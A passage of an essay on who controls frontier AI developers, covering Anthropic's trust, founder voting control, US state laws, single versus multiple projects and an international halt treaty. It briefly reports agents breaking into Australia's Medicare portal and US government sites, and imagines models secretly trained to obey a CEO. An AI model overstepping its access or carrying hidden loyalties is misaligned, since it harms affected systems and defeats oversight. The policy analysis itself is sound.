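Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It therefore created a trust with five seats, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors.

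Since the share sale in November 2026, a single share belonging to the seven founders has carried 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Amodei can't cast those votes alone. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

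Because of the founders' majority, public shareholders can't replace Anthropic's directors for moving too slowly, which weakens one excuse for hurrying. Shareholders can still sell their shares, though, and the company may need to raise more money from them.

The trust fully controls only three of its four seats, so its majority isn't secure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the listing, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and let employees vote on it instead. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on that committee. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders might therefore each be sure of three seats, with employees deciding the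 seventh. In OpenAI's 2023 dispute, employees sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive.

One of the trust's seats on the board was also empty in October 2026. This left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom shareholders had elected, including both Amodeis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the rules before the share sale. The trust's majority of seats therefore gave it little power until it filled the empty one.

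A large enough majority of shareholders can also override the trust. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. But the trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how large the majority must be now or whether the founders' 50.1% would count toward it.

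The trust is not known to have ever overruled Amodei. The trust and the board have to approve some risk reports, but it isn't clear who makes the final decision on an ordinary release. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board.

### Founders who hold the votes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule Hassabis. Pichai answers to the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. This is a strong check on Hassabis, but the people who could use it might want him to go faster, as Brin did when he urged 60-hour weeks.

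Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, and Musk has most of them at SpaceX, so other shareholders can't remove either of them. Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but the founders have voted them down. At these companies, any real check on the people in charge has to come from elsewhere, such as courts, regulators, customers or staff who threaten to leave.

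### Commitments and laws

On September 29, 2026, about 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House, where company heads signed a "morally binding" commitment with President Trump. It encourages companies to control their models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said this meant each company's own board, so an audit of Meta would go to directors he can replace. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for breaking its word.

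OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body since July, and they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how developers report incidents. Görgen thinks they have earned little trust on this. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

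State laws are stricter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar deadline in Australia would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion by September 3 at the latest. The fine for a first violation of the New York law is at most $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), about what Anthropic took in every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

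California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. A developer that breaks its own framework can face penalties, which makes promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that this has already happened. The separate framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law lacks the older framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability.

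Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But the audits don't start until 2028. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted AI that can fully automate AI research within 18 months of September 2026, or by around March 2028. If that is right, the first audits may come too late to influence how developers prepare for such AI.

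On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, partly because evaluators wouldn't need a license. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

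The bill would give an outside authority some power to overrule Anthropic, which a developer determined to keep the final say would probably not suggest. But requiring harm to be "imminent" is a demanding standard. If a developer secretly trained a model to obey its chief executive, an auditor might discover this years before it caused harm, and the government could struggle to convince a court in time.

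### One project or several

These laws and boards don't change how many developers there are. With fewer developers, each has less reason to rush because fewer rivals might finish first, but each also holds more power.

It is hard to say whether one AGI developer would be safer than several, because the rules they work under can matter more than their number. Suppose, using invented figures, that four rivals have a 30% chance of losing control of AGI, partly because they hurry, and a separate 3% chance that one of them uses it to seize power. A single project can take more time, so its risk of losing control is only 20%, but its risk of a seizure is 15%. The total risk is 33% with four developers and 35% with one. If strong oversight halved the single project's risk of a seizure, its total would fall to 27.5%, and one project would be safer. But if a verified speed limit cut the four rivals'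 risk of losing control to 22%, their total would be 25%, lower than the single project's even with strong oversight.

A single national project would stop American companies from racing one another. The government could pool their chips and researchers, protect one set of models from theft instead of several, and use part of its lead over China to work on safety.

A merged national project would still have foreign rivals, and governments might mind losing more than companies do. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving the number of teams makes the race no safer if the remaining teams mind losing twice as much. A merger could therefore leave the race as dangerous as before and put a country's most advanced AI under one head of government, who might use it to seize power. Staff who objected would also have no rival project in the country to join.

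Having several private developers would preserve that way out. Customers could also switch between them, and one company's AI could help protect people from another's. OpenAI argued similarly in November that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". But the developers would race each other, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that spreading the same resources over more firms makes the race more dangerous.

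One developer may also get far ahead of the others if AI research begins to speed itself up. People would then have faced the dangers of a race and still ended up with a single dominant developer, with whatever internal checks it happened to have.

Developers could reduce their number voluntarily. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. A developer without a control motive might do the same. OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish the charter, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to confirm the promise and explain how it has prepared to keep it. Three companies are only months apart, so the promise could soon matter. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help, so it could always avoid helping.

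An international project would address the race between countries too, and governments could divide control of it. For example, the United States, China and the European Union could each hold one of three digital keys. Running a new model could require all three keys, while any one key holder could shut it down, so none could use the AI against the others. This arrangement would suit a country whose only fear was falling behind.

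However, some country has to host a joint project's computers, and that country's army could seize them. Each member would also learn enough to start its own project if the joint one collapsed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: nobody, including international bodies, yet knows how to make advanced AI share human values. If they are right, a joint project could end in the same disaster, even though more governments shared responsibility for it.

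### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States and China would therefore lead a treaty together and bring in other countries through benefits, such as access to computing, or through sanctions.

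The treaty limits training by the number of calculations it takes:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Members must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a model that attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the treaty would have banned its training. People could keep using existing models. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so members could check compliance by finding existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring how data centers used them.

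On its own, a limit on calculations would weaken over time. If better methods cut the number of calculations needed for the same result to a third each year, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer, and to enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Such a ban is probably harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few researchers can develop an idea without a huge data center.

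A halt works whichever motive drives developers, because none of them has to fear that a rival will finish first and nobody gets a superintelligence to rule with. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might reveal secrets. They also think the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though fewer than the present course.

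The treaty's main weakness is that governments don't want it yet, as its designers admit. It would also create a new prize for anyone who wanted control, a council that would run the treaty and could change its limits. The council would presumably also have the most say over when the halt ended and who could start building again. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so other countries would have to trust the governments of the two leading contenders.

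### Which remedy for which motive

If developers hurry because of competition, joint limits on the pace of development, with inspections, are the natural remedy. But someone who wants control could obey those limits for years and still end up with sole control of AGI.

To prevent that, governments would have to limit who may command the most capable AI. Besides Cotra's rule that models must obey the law rather than the company, they could require several people's approval before a developer changes what a model obeys. Most measures work better against one motive than the other:

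| Measure | If competition drives the hurry | If a wish for control drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified joint limit | Lets every developer slow down | Delays AGI, but not who commands it |
| Merging developers into one project | Ends the race at home | Puts everything in one leader's reach |
| Breaking up the largest developer | Adds another racer | Makes it harder for one leader to dominate |
| AI that refuses illegal orders from its owner | Changes little | Removes much of what the owner could gain |
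| Several people's approval for changes to training | Costs a little time | Means that a plot needs accomplices |
| Audits that report to a public authority | Show developers that their rivals are complying | Can uncover secret models and hidden loyalties |

A government that misjudges why a few developers control AGI development could make things worse. If it blamed only competition, it might let the developers' own standards body set a joint limit, which would give those developers still more control. If it blamed only a desire for control, it might break up the leading developers and speed up the race.

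Outside audits are useful whether a few developers control AGI development by deliberate choice or because of competition, so governments can require them without first settling which it is. The auditors would need access to models that a company uses only internally, because an unreleased model could break a joint limit or help someone seize power. Fast incident reports and whistleblower protection also help in both cases.

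In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Transluce, had earlier discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed US government websites, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. Outsiders can find serious problems that a developer misses. But the arrangement is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it after an embarrassing finding. A law could prevent that by giving auditors a right of access and requiring them to send their reports to a public authority.

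Any report about hidden loyalties should go to Congress and the states where the companies operate at the same time as it goes to the White House. A president who wanted to seize power with a company's help would have a strong reason to suppress it.
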